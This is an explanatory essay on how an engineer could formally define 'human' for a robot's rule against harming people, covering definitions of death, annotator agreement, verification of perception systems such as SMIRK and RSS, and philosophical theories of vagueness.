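Both criteria contain the word "irreversible", which becomes harder to apply as resuscitation improves. When a patient's heart stops after doctors withdraw life support, the doctors could often restart it, but they don't because the patient or the family has refused further treatment. If "irreversible" means that nobody could reverse the loss, such a patient is not yet dead when the doctors declare death.

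Many doctors therefore prefer "permanent". Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, put a series of statements to about 40 experts from 18 countries and counted 75 per cent agreement as consensus. The panel agreed that a function is permanently absent if it will not resume by itself and nobody will restore it. The panel also accepted that five minutes without circulation is long enough to rule out a spontaneous restart in adults whose doctors have withdrawn life support.

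The permanence standard matches what doctors do, but it makes death depend partly on other people's decisions. Suppose two patients' hearts stopped five minutes ago and they are in exactly the same physical condition. If a team is about to resuscitate one and the other has refused resuscitation, only the patient who refused is dead under this standard. For a robot that can restart hearts, the definition would be circular, because the patient is dead if nobody will intervene, and the robot might not intervene because it classifies the patient as dead.

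The phrase "all functions" causes a different problem. Some patients who meet every clinical test still have a working hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that controls the release of certain hormones. Such a patient does not meet the Act's brain criterion if it is read literally, but the medical guidelines allow a doctor to declare death. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes several ways to resolve this conflict. Lewis and colleagues would amend the law to permit a declaration of death while hormone release continues. Omelianchuk and colleagues would replace "all functions" with the capacity for consciousness, the ability to breathe unaided and the brain stem reflexes. Some doctors would abandon the concept of brain death.

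The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the Act, began trying to revise it in 2020. One draft required "permanent coma, permanent cessation of spontaneous respiratory functions, and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes". The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* opposed this wording on the grounds that a person in a coma is still alive. NYU Langone reports that medical organisations and patient groups also disagreed about whether doctors should need the family's consent to switch off a ventilator after declaring death.

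The commission paused the work in 2023, and the drafting committee's leaders confirmed this in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024). The Hastings Center's commentary *The Enigma of Brain Death* traces the deadlock to the discovery that biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death. The original Act had assumed that the body soon dies once the brain stops coordinating it.

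The experts whom Procaccio and colleagues surveyed agreed that a single worldwide definition of death would be valuable, and they agreed on how to state one based on the brain, but they reached no consensus on which definition the world should adopt. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains that in New Jersey, a patient with a religious objection to brain death can require doctors to use only the heart and lung criterion. If an ambulance robot took a brain-dead patient with such an objection from New York to New Jersey, he could be legally dead when they left and legally alive when they arrived.

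### Whom people call dead

An engineer who found the law too unsettled might ask what ordinary people mean by "dead". Siminoff, Burant and Youngner telephoned 1,351 randomly selected adults in Ohio for *Death and organ procurement* (2004) and described three patients to them. *Many people still misunderstand "brain death" and its relation to organ donation* summarizes the results.

| Patient | Called dead by | Legal status |
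|---|---|---|
| Brain-dead | 86 per cent | dead |
| In a coma | 57 per cent | alive |
| In a persistent vegetative state | 34 per cent | alive |

A definition that followed the majority would exclude coma patients from the rule's protection, although some of them wake up. The figures probably don't reflect what people mean by "dead". Some of the disagreement was about medical facts, since 28 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that a brain-dead patient can still hear. Others may have used "dead" to mean that the patient had no hope of recovery. About a third were willing to donate the organs of at least one patient whom they had just classified as alive.

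*Abandoning the dead donor rule?* (Nair-Collins, Green and Sutin, 2015) later reported a national survey on a related question. According to the National Catholic Register's *Doctors Push to Allow Death by Organ Donation*, 1,096 Americans read about a man in an irreversible coma who had agreed to donate his organs. The survey explicitly described removing his organs as causing his death, so it measured what people would permit rather than whether they considered him dead.

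### A skier without a pulse

In May 1999 Anna Bågenholm, a doctor skiing near Narvik in Norway, fell into a frozen stream, and the ice trapped her in the water for 80 minutes. When rescuers pulled her out, she had no pulse, was not breathing, and had dilated pupils. At the hospital in Tromsø her body temperature was 13.7 °C. Doctors warmed her blood with a heart-lung machine until her heart restarted. She recovered almost completely and went back to work as a doctor.

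Any sensor on a rescue robot would have indicated that she was dead. A thermal camera would have shown a body far colder than most people who have been dead for an hour. She survived because cold greatly reduces the brain's need for oxygen, which is why doctors say that nobody is dead until they are warm and dead. *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death* reports that the 2023 American guidelines on brain death require at least 24 hours of observation after a very cold patient has warmed to 36 °C.

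The robot's difficulty is not only that its sensors are crude. Whether a loss is irreversible depends on what would happen later, under treatment, and no measurement of the body at one moment contains that. The signs that a robot can measure are also unreliable in both directions:

| Sign | Living person without it | Legally dead person with it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | a patient whom an anaesthetist has paralysed | a brain-dead patient whose spinal reflexes move an arm |
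| Warmth | Bågenholm | anyone who died ten minutes ago |
| Breathing movements | someone who has just choked | a brain-dead patient on a ventilator |
| Pulse | a patient whose heart pump moves blood in a steady stream | a brain-dead patient with a beating heart |

A few signs, such as advanced decomposition or decapitation, establish that a person is dead. Ambulance crews rely on signs like these when no doctor is present. A robot could use them as an inner bound for the dead, a set containing only undisputed cases, but most people who have recently died show none of them.

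### How rescue contests treat signs of life

Rescue robots have to look for survivors without knowing who is alive. In RoboCup Rescue, a contest in which robots search a mock disaster site, organisers have represented victims with dolls fitted with artificial signs of life: heat, sound, movement and carbon dioxide. The robots reported which signs they found and where. This leaves human rescuers to decide whether to dig for someone who shows only one sign.

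In the DARPA Triage Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, drones and ground robots search for casualties and report their injuries, heart rate, breathing and alertness, so that medics know whom to treat first. The first scored event took place in Georgia in 2024. Live actors play some of the casualties, and the organisers use manikins for others, for instance to show injuries that no actor could have.

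The manikins make the contest safe and repeatable, but a team can score well by treating every manikin as a patient, so the results are weak evidence of whether a robot can tell the living from the dead. Human medics use a test that most of these robots can't perform. Under a common American triage method, a medic who finds an adult not breathing first repositions the head to open the airway. If breathing starts, the patient gets top priority for treatment. If it doesn't, the medic tags the patient as dead or beyond help. A drone that tagged people who weren't breathing without first opening their airways would give up on some who could have been saved.

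The medic's tag ranks people for treatment when there aren't enough medics. It isn't a legal finding of death, and it shouldn't cancel the protective rule. A robot that skips someone with such a tag must still not drive over them.

### Human until declared dead

Because the robot can't establish death from a body, the engineer can let somebody else's record settle it, as she did with crates:

∀x ((HumanBody(x) ∧ ¬DeclaredDead(x)) → ¬Harms(robot, x))

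This protects Bågenholm in the stream, the coma patient whom most Ohioans called dead, and anyone in a vegetative state. The robot doesn't need a theory of death, but the proof depends on the premise that nobody declares a living person dead.

People declared dead are occasionally still alive. In August 2020 a doctor in Michigan declared a 20-year-old woman dead by telephone, based on a report from paramedics at her home. Workers at a Detroit funeral home later found her breathing. Courts also sometimes declare a missing man dead after several years. If he then walked into the workshop, a robot that identified him by name would treat him as no longer covered by the rule. The rule therefore has to rely on a declaration about a particular body that somebody has examined.

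The default also gets in the way of work on bodies that nobody has declared dead. After an earthquake, a burial robot could carry undeclared bodies as gently as it would carry unconscious patients, but it might have to wait days for the district's only doctor before it could bury them. A robot on an archaeological dig could not lift a Bronze Age skull from its torso, because nobody ever certified the death. The engineer can solve the archaeologist's problem by exempting bare skeletons, which belong to the inner bound for the dead.

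Organ recovery leaves the least time, because organs begin to deteriorate once circulation stops, and any delay in getting a record to a surgical robot may damage them. The engineer still shouldn't let the robot start early. The panel in Procaccio and colleagues' paper agreed that surgeons must never begin removing organs before someone has lawfully and clinically determined death, even if the donor wanted them to. It also agreed that whoever determines death should have no part in the donation. A designer can build this in by having the robot reject any declaration of death that comes from the transplant team's accounts.

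### A separate rule for the dead

Once a doctor has declared a patient dead, the default removes all protection from the body. The workshop arm could then clamp it with 400 newtons, as it would a crate, which almost everyone would find appalling. If the human predicate still covered the dead, the arm could not do this, but a robot would also be forbidden to assist at an autopsy, a cremation or an organ recovery, because cutting or burning a human being is harm.

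The engineer can avoid both results with another rule. Let Damages(robot, x) mean that the robot does something to x that would harm a living person, and let Authorised(robot, x) mean that someone entitled to do so has ordered that procedure for that body:

∀x ((HumanBody(x) ∧ DeclaredDead(x) ∧ Damages(robot, x)) → Authorised(robot, x))

A pathologist can authorise an autopsy, and a family can authorise a cremation. Without such authorisation, the robot must handle a dead body as carefully as a living person's. Together, the rules cover every human body, including unusual cases. Different places can require different authorisations without changing what "human" means.

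The separate rule makes a false declaration of death less dangerous. Under the simple default, the woman in Michigan would have lost her protection from every robot as soon as the doctor hung up. Under the separate rule, a robot could have harmed her only if somebody had also ordered a procedure. That requirement gives another person a reason to look at her first, though it isn't an independent check, because an embalmer relies on the declaration too.

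The robot should also check the body itself, and stop if a supposedly dead body shows signs of life. But a brain-dead organ donor has a beating heart and, on a ventilator, a chest that rises and falls, so a robot that stopped for either could never help with the operation. The record therefore has to state which criterion the doctor used to declare death. If it was the heart and lung criterion, the robot should stop for a heartbeat or a breath. If it was the brain criterion, the robot should ignore the heartbeat and the chest movement caused by the ventilator, but stop if the donor coughs or tries to breathe unaided.

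## Checking the finished definition

The engineer's definition now has rules for living people, the unborn, the dead and people inside objects. Before anyone uses it in a proof, she should check that it classifies every case, that no two clauses contradict each other, that different people apply the wording in the same way, and that it can be linked to sensor tests.

### Thirty-two combinations

To find cases without a verdict, she lists the attributes that have caused trouble and combines them:

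- life state: unborn, awake, unconscious or not alive;
- outermost covering: none, a costume, a protective suit or a vehicle;
- kind: a real body or a likeness.

That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. She should remove only those that can't happen, however odd the rest look. A likeness was never alive, so she can remove the 12 in which a likeness is unborn, awake or unconscious. This leaves 20 cases, 16 real and 4 likenesses. She should keep the case of a fetus in a protective suit, because a pregnant welder's suit covers her fetus too.

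Each row of the table stands for four cases, one for each covering.

| Object | May the robot harm or damage it? | Does the robot take orders from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real, awake | no | only if the face is visible |
| Real, unconscious | no | no |
| Real, unborn | depends on the separate rules; no verdict outside the womb | no |
| Real, not alive | only with authorisation, once somebody has declared the death | no |
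| Likeness | yes, but if it is in a vehicle, somebody must first rule out a human inside | no |

The gap is in the row for the unborn. Her rules for them limit radiation, drugs and contact with the abdomen, so they protect a fetus whose mother is a passenger in a car. But they don't cover frozen embryos in the back of a courier's van, so the parking robot could leave the van on the hot roof without breaking a rule.

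Gaps like this are easy to miss because the robot treats a case that nobody considered the same as one that somebody chose to leave unprotected. The engineer therefore needs a written decision for every case, including those where the decision is "no protection".

A definition can also give a bad verdict. If it requires a visible face, for example, the robot ignores orders from a firefighter in breathing gear. The definition still passes this check, which only detects missing verdicts.

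### Two clauses that clash

Suppose two colleagues each add a clause. One has copied a labelling policy under which occupants count as part of the vehicle, and the other wants to be certain that the rule protects every child:

- Occupants: ∀x (InVehicle(x) → ¬Human(x))
- Children: ∀x (Child(x) → Human(x))

Both sound reasonable on their own, but the engineer can use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver to check whether they clash. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem such a program solves as finding out whether any values of a formula's variables make the formula true.

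If she enters only the two clauses, the solver answers that they are satisfiable, and may offer as an example a child who is on the pavement and human. The clauses are compatible as long as no child ever gets into a car. So she has to add a case. Mia is a child in a car seat:

Child(Mia) ∧ InVehicle(Mia)

The occupants clause makes Human(Mia) false, but the children clause makes it true. No assignment satisfies both, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Many solvers can also list a set of conflicting clauses, which helps when the definition has two hundred clauses.

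The 20 cases in her grid would not have exposed this clash because none of them includes age. The grid has to include every attribute that any clause uses. If she had missed the clash and Mia had been in the model, she could have proved anything about the robot, as with the giant Robert Wadlow.

An exception for children would protect Mia but not her mother in the driver's seat. Deleting the occupants clause is a better fix, since the container rule already treats the people in a car as separate from the car.

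The solver can also help find cases that the definition leaves open, which are those where either answer is consistent with it. For example, neither clause applies to an adult on the pavement, so the solver finds no contradiction whether the engineer adds that she is human or that she isn't.

### Ninety per cent agreement

People sometimes have to interpret a definition, for example when they label training images or record that a crate is empty. Such a definition is only as good as their ability to apply it in the same way. The usual test is to give several people the same cases and compare their judgments. The share of cases on which they agree can be a very misleading measure of this, though it is the obvious one.

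Suppose two judges each label 100 objects, each of them says "human" 90 times, and they agree on 90 of the objects:

| | Judge B: human | Judge B: not human |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: human | 85 | 5 |
| Judge A: not human | 5 | 5 |

Two judges who said "human" 90 per cent of the time at random, without looking, would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of objects. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judges got beyond that. With p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

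κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows why 0.44 is a fair score. Both judges called 5 of the objects non-human, and they disagreed about 10 others. Most of the objects they agreed on were ones nobody would dispute.

The same thing happens with real driving data. For *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023), five annotators labelled the same set of at least 5,400 people from six datasets. The team measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges.

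| Attribute | Agreement (per cent) | Expected by chance (per cent) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a group or alone | 94.6 | 39.9 | 0.91 |
| Means of transport | 95.0 | 68.8 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 76.3 | 37.6 | 0.62 |
| Skin tone | 73.5 | 48.1 | 0.49 |
| Adult or child | 94.7 | 90.9 | 0.42 |

Agreement was about 95 per cent for three of the attributes, but kappa ranged from 0.42 to 0.91. Age had the lowest kappa because only about 1 per cent of the people in the datasets were children, so annotators could agree most of the time by answering "adult".

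A low kappa doesn't always mean the wording is bad, though. Much of the disagreement about age was between annotators who gave an answer and annotators who chose "unknown". If we leave out everyone any annotator marked "unknown", only 50 of the remaining 5,352 people were labelled both "adult" and "child". The engineer should therefore count "unknown" answers separately from conflicting labels. She should also make roughly half her test cases hard, because she learns very little from a set made up almost entirely of obvious humans.

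These figures are only indirect evidence about the word "human", because the annotators were describing things that somebody had already labelled as people. That earlier labelling was imperfect too, since Fernández Llorca and colleagues' guidelines include an instruction for when the "person" in the box turns out to be a pole or a tree.

Their way of training annotators is worth copying. Everyone labelled the same images in one session, wrote the answers on paper, compared them and argued about the differences. The team then added whatever they settled to the guidelines. But people who took part in that argument may agree because they remember it. To test the written definition, the engineer needs new judges who have only the text.

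Chan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, studied plain mistakes in vehicle labels: some vehicles had no box, some boxes contained no vehicle, and others fitted badly or included parts that were out of sight. The team relabelled the same 1,449 images in three ways: by fixed thresholds, by the annotator's best judgement, and by only deleting boxes that were clearly wrong. They trained three kinds of detector on each version. Better labels raised a standard accuracy score by up to 9 per cent, but deleting the boxes with no visible vehicle from the training data helped only two of the three detectors. Some labels remained controversial after the relabelling, and someone still had to estimate whether a vehicle met one of the fixed thresholds, which required at least 20 per cent of it to be visible.

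Judges can also agree on a wrong answer. They could reach a kappa of 1 by all calling coma patients dead, as more than half of the people in the Ohio survey did. If the engineer is using an outer bound, her judges only have to agree that it includes everything any of them would call human.

### How SMIRK turned "pedestrian" into numbers

The checks so far have concerned the definition's wording. To use the definition in a robot, the engineer also needs requirements that a tester can measure. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete example, a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

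SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. When the radar finds an object that the car will reach in under four seconds, a neural network examines the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects anything that looks too different from the training images. The team replaced the main requirement with numerical targets and checked whether they were met on images not used in training. The table gives four of these targets.

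| Requirement | Target (per cent) | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected within 80 m | at least 93 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 3 | 0.13 | 2.3 |

Borg and colleagues' conclusion that the system meets all its requirements is doubtful for the last row. That requirement, as written, is that 99 per cent of runs must be free of repeated misses, which allows 1 per cent to fail, but they tested against a limit of 3 per cent. With the cage on, the system passes the test but fails the written requirement. The slip is small, and anyone can find it because the team published everything, but it shows how a specification can change between being written and being tested.

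For a protective rule, the effect of SMIRK's safety cage, which rejects detected objects it classes as anomalies, matters more. Within 80 metres, the cage cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. That is about nine more such images for every false positive removed, and some of those false positives were badly fitting boxes around real children. Once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK continues to treat it as an anomaly, whatever later images show.

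The team accepted this, even though they rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, because a driver can still brake if she sees the pedestrian but can do nothing if the car brakes for no reason. A robot without a driver has no such backup, so the trade-off behind these targets would not make sense for it.

The misses had less effect in the complete simulated system than the table suggests. The team chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of a pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and so on, so that every pair of values appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two because it was too close to stop.

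"Pedestrian" has quite a narrow meaning in these results. The simulator's catalogue supplied eight figures: six adults in various clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. SMIRK had to distinguish them from spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, but not from mannequins. Pedestrians appeared one at a time, in daylight, on a country road. They were always upright because the team did not design SMIRK for people who are sitting or lying down, so Ben would have been outside its requirements.

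Even within those limits, a requirement that tolerates 7 per cent of misses can't establish the sensing premise.

### Letting a simulator supply the meaning

Girard-Satabin and colleagues want to prove properties of perception rather than rely on test scores. They divide "never run over a pedestrian" into detecting all pedestrians and avoiding all those detected, which correspond to the sensing and control premises. The first part is the obstacle to a proof, because nobody can specify exactly which images contain a pedestrian.

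Their solution is to start from the simulator's settings. Let s be a complete list of settings, such as the number of pedestrians, their positions and the weather. The simulator g turns s into an image, g(s), and the perception software p tries to recover the settings from the image. The property to prove is:

∀s ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

In words, for every possible setting s, what the software recovers differs from the truth by at most a small error ε. If only the pedestrians matter, the software can recover just their number and positions. The formula doesn't need to describe what a pedestrian looks like, because s already includes each one's position.

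Unlike testing, the proof would cover every image the simulator could produce. The paper's toy example uses small black-and-white images in which a white pixel is an obstacle, and the network must raise an alert if any obstacle is in the bottom half. Even at 9 by 9 pixels there are 2⁸¹ possible images, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could test them all, but a solver can reason about them together. According to the abstract, the team verified this network, but the paper leaves the experimental results to a later version. A realistic simulator would be far harder, since somebody would have to translate it into logic as well.

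If somebody managed such a proof, it would cover only what the simulator draws when its settings call for a pedestrian. If the simulator can't draw a man asleep on the floor or a woman in a bear costume, the proof doesn't cover them. The engineer can reuse her grid as a list of what the simulator must be able to draw before she relies on it.

People have to label recordings of real streets before anyone knows the right answers. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents a partial solution, a logic for writing rules about what a detector reports over time. One such rule could be that the detector must give each new object a class within a second and then not change it. A program can check that rule without knowing what the object really was. In one short recorded sequence, a detector classified a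 person as a cyclist and, two frames later, as a pedestrian.

That change is harmless under the protective rule, because both are human. The engineer would want a narrower version that requires a reason whenever the robot stops classifying something as human. This check would catch a detector whose classifications waver, but not one that always mistook the sleeping man for a sack.

### What the proof then establishes

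Once the definition has passed these checks, a proof of the protective rule shows that the robot harms no human if the sensing and control premises hold. Engineers can check the control premise by reading the robot's program, but evidence for the sensing premise comes from tests like those run on SMIRK.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster, computer scientists who study how to verify autonomous systems, propose to prove only what depends on the program. They verify that the robot never chooses an action that it believes will harm a human:

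∀a (Chooses(robot, a) → ¬Believes(robot, a harms a human))

This target is realistic because the part of the program that makes choices works with a limited set of beliefs. Software can check every combination of them and confirm that none leads to a forbidden choice. The target also rules out a robot that knowingly runs somebody over to save time.

The rule still doesn't cover false beliefs. If the robot in the South Korean packing plant did take the man for a box, it could have satisfied this rule while crushing him. The rule also permits an action when the robot has no belief about whether it will harm anyone. The engineer could strengthen the rule by requiring the robot to choose only actions that it believes will harm nobody. The robot would then have to stop for a lump under a tarpaulin until it had formed a belief about whether its action would harm anyone, but the rule would still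 permit harm if that belief was wrong.

Self-driving cars have prompted a public argument about the same dependence on assumptions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model proposed by engineers at Mobileye, sets out how a car must behave to avoid causing accidents. For instance, a car near a pedestrian must always be able to brake in time to stay at least 50 centimetres away, even if it first accelerates throughout its reaction time.

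An advocate of provably safe cars claimed that if everyone on the road followed the rules, the cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A critic replied that the road might be slippery, that the software might misread the layout of the road from accurate sensor data, and that real pedestrians don't follow the model's assumptions. The advocate then narrowed his claim to accidents that the cars would cause. He argued that no car could get anywhere if it had to be certain of never hitting someone who jumps out from behind an obstacle.

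He is right about the physics. A car at 30 km/h needs more than 4 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard without delay, so it will hit a child who runs out 3 metres ahead. But the critic was objecting to how people would interpret the theorem, and on that point the critic had the stronger argument. A car that hits this child can still satisfy "never causes an accident", but not the broader guarantee "never harms a human". Even the narrower guarantee depends on the car recognising whom it has to avoid. The 50-centimetre rule applies to pedestrians, and Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as one.

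## Does vagueness make a complete definition impossible?

The engineer may have been attempting something impossible. A word is vague if there is no evident sharp line between the things it applies to and the things it doesn't, and "human" seems to be vague. A predicate that returns true or false for every object has to draw such a line, so a complete formal definition of "human" may have to misrepresent the word.

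### Twenty-three million steps

The sorites paradox takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its premises are that one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and that if some number of grains isn't enough for a heap, adding one more won't make it enough. Together they imply that a million grains don't make a heap.

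"Human being" produces the same paradox. Suppose that development from fertilisation to birth takes 266 days, which is 22,982,400 seconds. Then:

1. Start: at second 0, a newly fertilised cell is not a human being.
2. Step: for every n, if it is not a human being at second n, it is not a human being at second n + 1.
3. Conclusion: at second 22,982,400, the newborn baby is not a human being.

The conclusion is false, but it follows from two statements that many people would accept. Those who believe that a human being begins at fertilisation will reject the statement about the start of the series. But fertilisation takes about a day, so they face the same puzzle if the series begins a day earlier, with a sperm and an egg that haven't met. The other proposed starting points for a human life also take time. Gastrulation, for example, takes days, and a birth can take hours.

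The argument also works in reverse. A newborn is a human being, and going back one second never changes whether something is a human being, so the fertilised cell is a human being and so is the egg before it. Since the same reasoning would prove both that the embryo is a human being and that the baby isn't, neither side in the dispute about the unborn can use it against the other.

The same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about dying. A man whose heart stopped a moment ago is still alive, and if no single second turns a living man into a dead one, he must still be alive a week later. Doctors may wait five minutes before declaring such a patient dead, but nobody thinks he dies at exactly the five-minute mark.

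The step is the obvious statement to reject. The logician George Boolos observed that steps like this one imply absurdities as well as plausible claims about neighbours. Here, the step implies that if the fertilised cell isn't a human being, the newborn isn't one either. But in classical logic, rejecting the step means accepting that there is a last second before the change:

∃n (¬Human(n) ∧ Human(n + 1))

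This leads to an argument against the engineer's whole project:

1. Switch: a total definition that is right about both ends of the series changes its answer at one particular second.
2. No line: nothing in the meaning of "human being" picks out that second.
3. Match: an adequate definition gives exactly the answers that the meaning of "human being" supports.
4. Therefore no total definition is adequate.

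A definition that classifies every case as human or not human must draw a line somewhere. The main theories of vagueness disagree about whether the meaning of "human being" already includes a line for the definition to match.

| Theory | Is there a second when it becomes a human being? |
|---|---|
| Williamson: vagueness is ignorance | yes, but nobody can know which |
| Fine: truth on every acceptable line | yes, but no particular second is the one |
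| Degrees of truth | no, "it is human" gradually becomes truer |
| Unger: vague words apply to nothing | no, because nothing is ever a human being |

### A line that nobody can find

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks there is a sharp line between what counts as "human" and what doesn't. In his view, speakers jointly fix where it falls through everything they are disposed to say using the word, but nobody could survey all that usage or work out where it puts the line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, he compares the position of such a line to the weather in the distant future, which also depends on too many small influences for anyone to predict.

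Suppose that the line is at second 1,300,000, early on day 16, and that the engineer chooses that second. She is right only by luck, because if people had used the word slightly differently, the line would have been a few seconds away and she would have made the same choice. Williamson concludes that people cannot know whether the word applies in cases close to the line.

If Williamson is right, one of the 23 million possible definitions is both total and adequate, so the argument against the engineer fails. But this hardly helps her, because she could not confirm by any test that she had found it. Williamson also suggests that when usage is evenly balanced between applying a word and withholding it, the word doesn't apply. A protective rule should err toward protection, but an engineer who used this suggestion as a tie-break would leave the most evenly disputed cases unprotected.

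Critics doubt that ordinary usage could single out one second. Williamson seems to need a line that nobody can know, and nobody can know how usage fixes it or fully know the pattern of usage involved. Collins's *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* also reviews objections to Williamson's argument that vague words have precise boundaries. Williamson replies that no theory of language can calculate what a word means from how people use it, so it is unfair to demand this only of his. That is a fair answer to the demand for a calculation, but it doesn't explain why usage would favour second 1,300,000 over the next one.

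### Every acceptable line at once

In 1975 Kit Fine developed a different theory, supervaluationism. On this theory, people have never decided exactly where "human" begins, so there are many acceptable ways to draw the line. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the only acceptable places to draw the line are days 16, 130 and 266. "The newborn is human" is true on all three. "The fetus is human on day 100" is true on one and false on two, so it is neither true nor false. "There is a second when it becomes human" is true on all three, although each puts that second at a different time. The philosopher David Lewis compared this to owing someone a horse when there is no particular horse that you owe.

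Fine's theory suits a community that roughly agrees on the meaning of a word and has left the details open. The dispute about embryos is more fundamental, because someone who believes human life begins at fertilisation thinks a line at birth is wrong, rather than an acceptable alternative. The engineer can still use Fine's method by including every line that any party to the dispute would draw.

Let Humanᵢ(x) mean that x is human according to line i. The robot obeys the protective rule on every line if:

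∀i ∀x (Humanᵢ(x) → ¬Harms(robot, x))

This is logically equivalent to:

∀x ((∃i Humanᵢ(x)) → ¬Harms(robot, x))

The robot must not harm anything that counts as human under at least one way of drawing the line. The set of all such things is the smallest possible outer bound. If the robot must obey only humans, the same method requires a speaker to count as human under every way of drawing the line. The set of all such speakers is the largest possible inner bound.

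Many philosophers dislike a theory on which "there is a second when it becomes human" is true but no example of such a second exists. Williamson showed that supervaluationists also have to give up some standard rules of proof, including proof by contradiction, if the language includes a word for "definitely". Proof checkers for classical logic rely on those rules. The engineer can avoid this problem by writing about the lines directly in ordinary logic, as in the formulas above. But she still has to list the acceptable lines, and "acceptable" is vague too.

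Fine has since changed his mind, and in a 2020 book he denies that any case can be borderline by itself. On his view, someone who works through the series has to suspend judgement somewhere, but not at any particular second. If he is right, an annotator who marks a single embryo "undecided" is recording how it compares with the other cases in front of her, not a fact about that embryo. Williamson objects that Fine's new logic rules out too many harmless inferences.

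### Half human

On a third kind of theory, truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1. "It is human" might have degree 0 at fertilisation, 0.5 on day 133 and 1 at birth, rising by 1/22,982,400 every second. In one standard system, which the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz devised, an if-then statement loses truth only to the extent that the "then" part is less true than the "if" part. The claim that a single second makes no difference then has a truth value of:

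1 − 1/22,982,400 ≈ 0.99999996

The argument is so persuasive because each step is almost completely true, even though the small losses of truth add up to 1 over the whole series.

A robot that must either press or not press needs a rule for turning degrees into actions. If the engineer tells it to protect anything that is human to degree 0.5 or more, she draws a sharp line at day 133. She could instead make the protection gradual, for example by letting the arm press with up to 400 − 300d newtons on something that is human to degree d. The limit then falls from 400 newtons for a crate to 100 for a person, and one second of development changes it by about 0.000013 newtons. A gradual limit works for force, but not for all-or-nothing actions, such as a fertility clinic's robot discarding an embryo.

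The engineer also shouldn't treat these degrees as probabilities. Saying an embryo is human to degree 0.5 doesn't mean there is a 50 per cent chance of finding out that it is human, so her formula for setting a probability threshold doesn't apply.

The main objection is that nothing justifies the exact numbers. The steady rise from 0 to 1 was invented, and any other curve would be too. Degrees replace one unjustified line between human and non-human with infinitely many, such as the line between things that are human to degree 0.32 or less and things that are human to a higher degree. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A defender can reply that adding lines can improve a model, just as a polygon with a thousand sides models a circle well even though a single straight line does not.

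That reply makes it reasonable to model being human as a matter of degree, but a single scale would still force the engineer into comparisons that make little sense, such as whether a 12-week fetus is more or less human than a brain-dead patient on a ventilator. Collins nevertheless thinks fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth, may offer a way out of the paradox without drawing indefensible borders.

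### No humans at all

Peter Unger took the most drastic position in 1979, arguing that because one more grain never makes a heap, there are no heaps and, by the same reasoning, no human beings.

If nothing is human, every machine satisfies the protective rule, and the rule protects no one. Unger admitted that it is useful to talk as if vague words applied to things. But a robot's specification would then need to define whatever that talk is about, which is the problem the engineer started with.

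Few philosophers have followed Unger, because he gives up a very certain belief to save a less certain one. We have better reason to believe that a newborn is a human being than to believe a general claim about 23 million seconds. The reversed argument starts from the premise that the newborn is human and uses an equally plausible step to conclude that everything in the series is human. Unger has to reject that premise, and nothing in the paradox favours doing so.

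### Drawing a line by decree

A total definition is easy to write. "False for every x" is one, and so is "true for every x". For the unborn, the engineer could write that a human being exists from second 1,209,600, the end of day 14. That definition covers every case in the series and classifies both ends correctly.

Legislators regularly set precise limits where the underlying boundary is vague. The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 prohibited researchers from keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament needed a limit that scientists could follow and inspectors could check, and it could set one without claiming to know when a human being begins.

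Choosing a cut-off for a word is different from discovering what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "child". A speaker can't make the word literally mean "anyone under 18" just by intending it to, but he can use it that way for a special purpose. If he admits that he is departing from ordinary usage, he doesn't have to defend the cut-off as true. People should judge it by whether it is simple and useful and classifies most clear cases as before.

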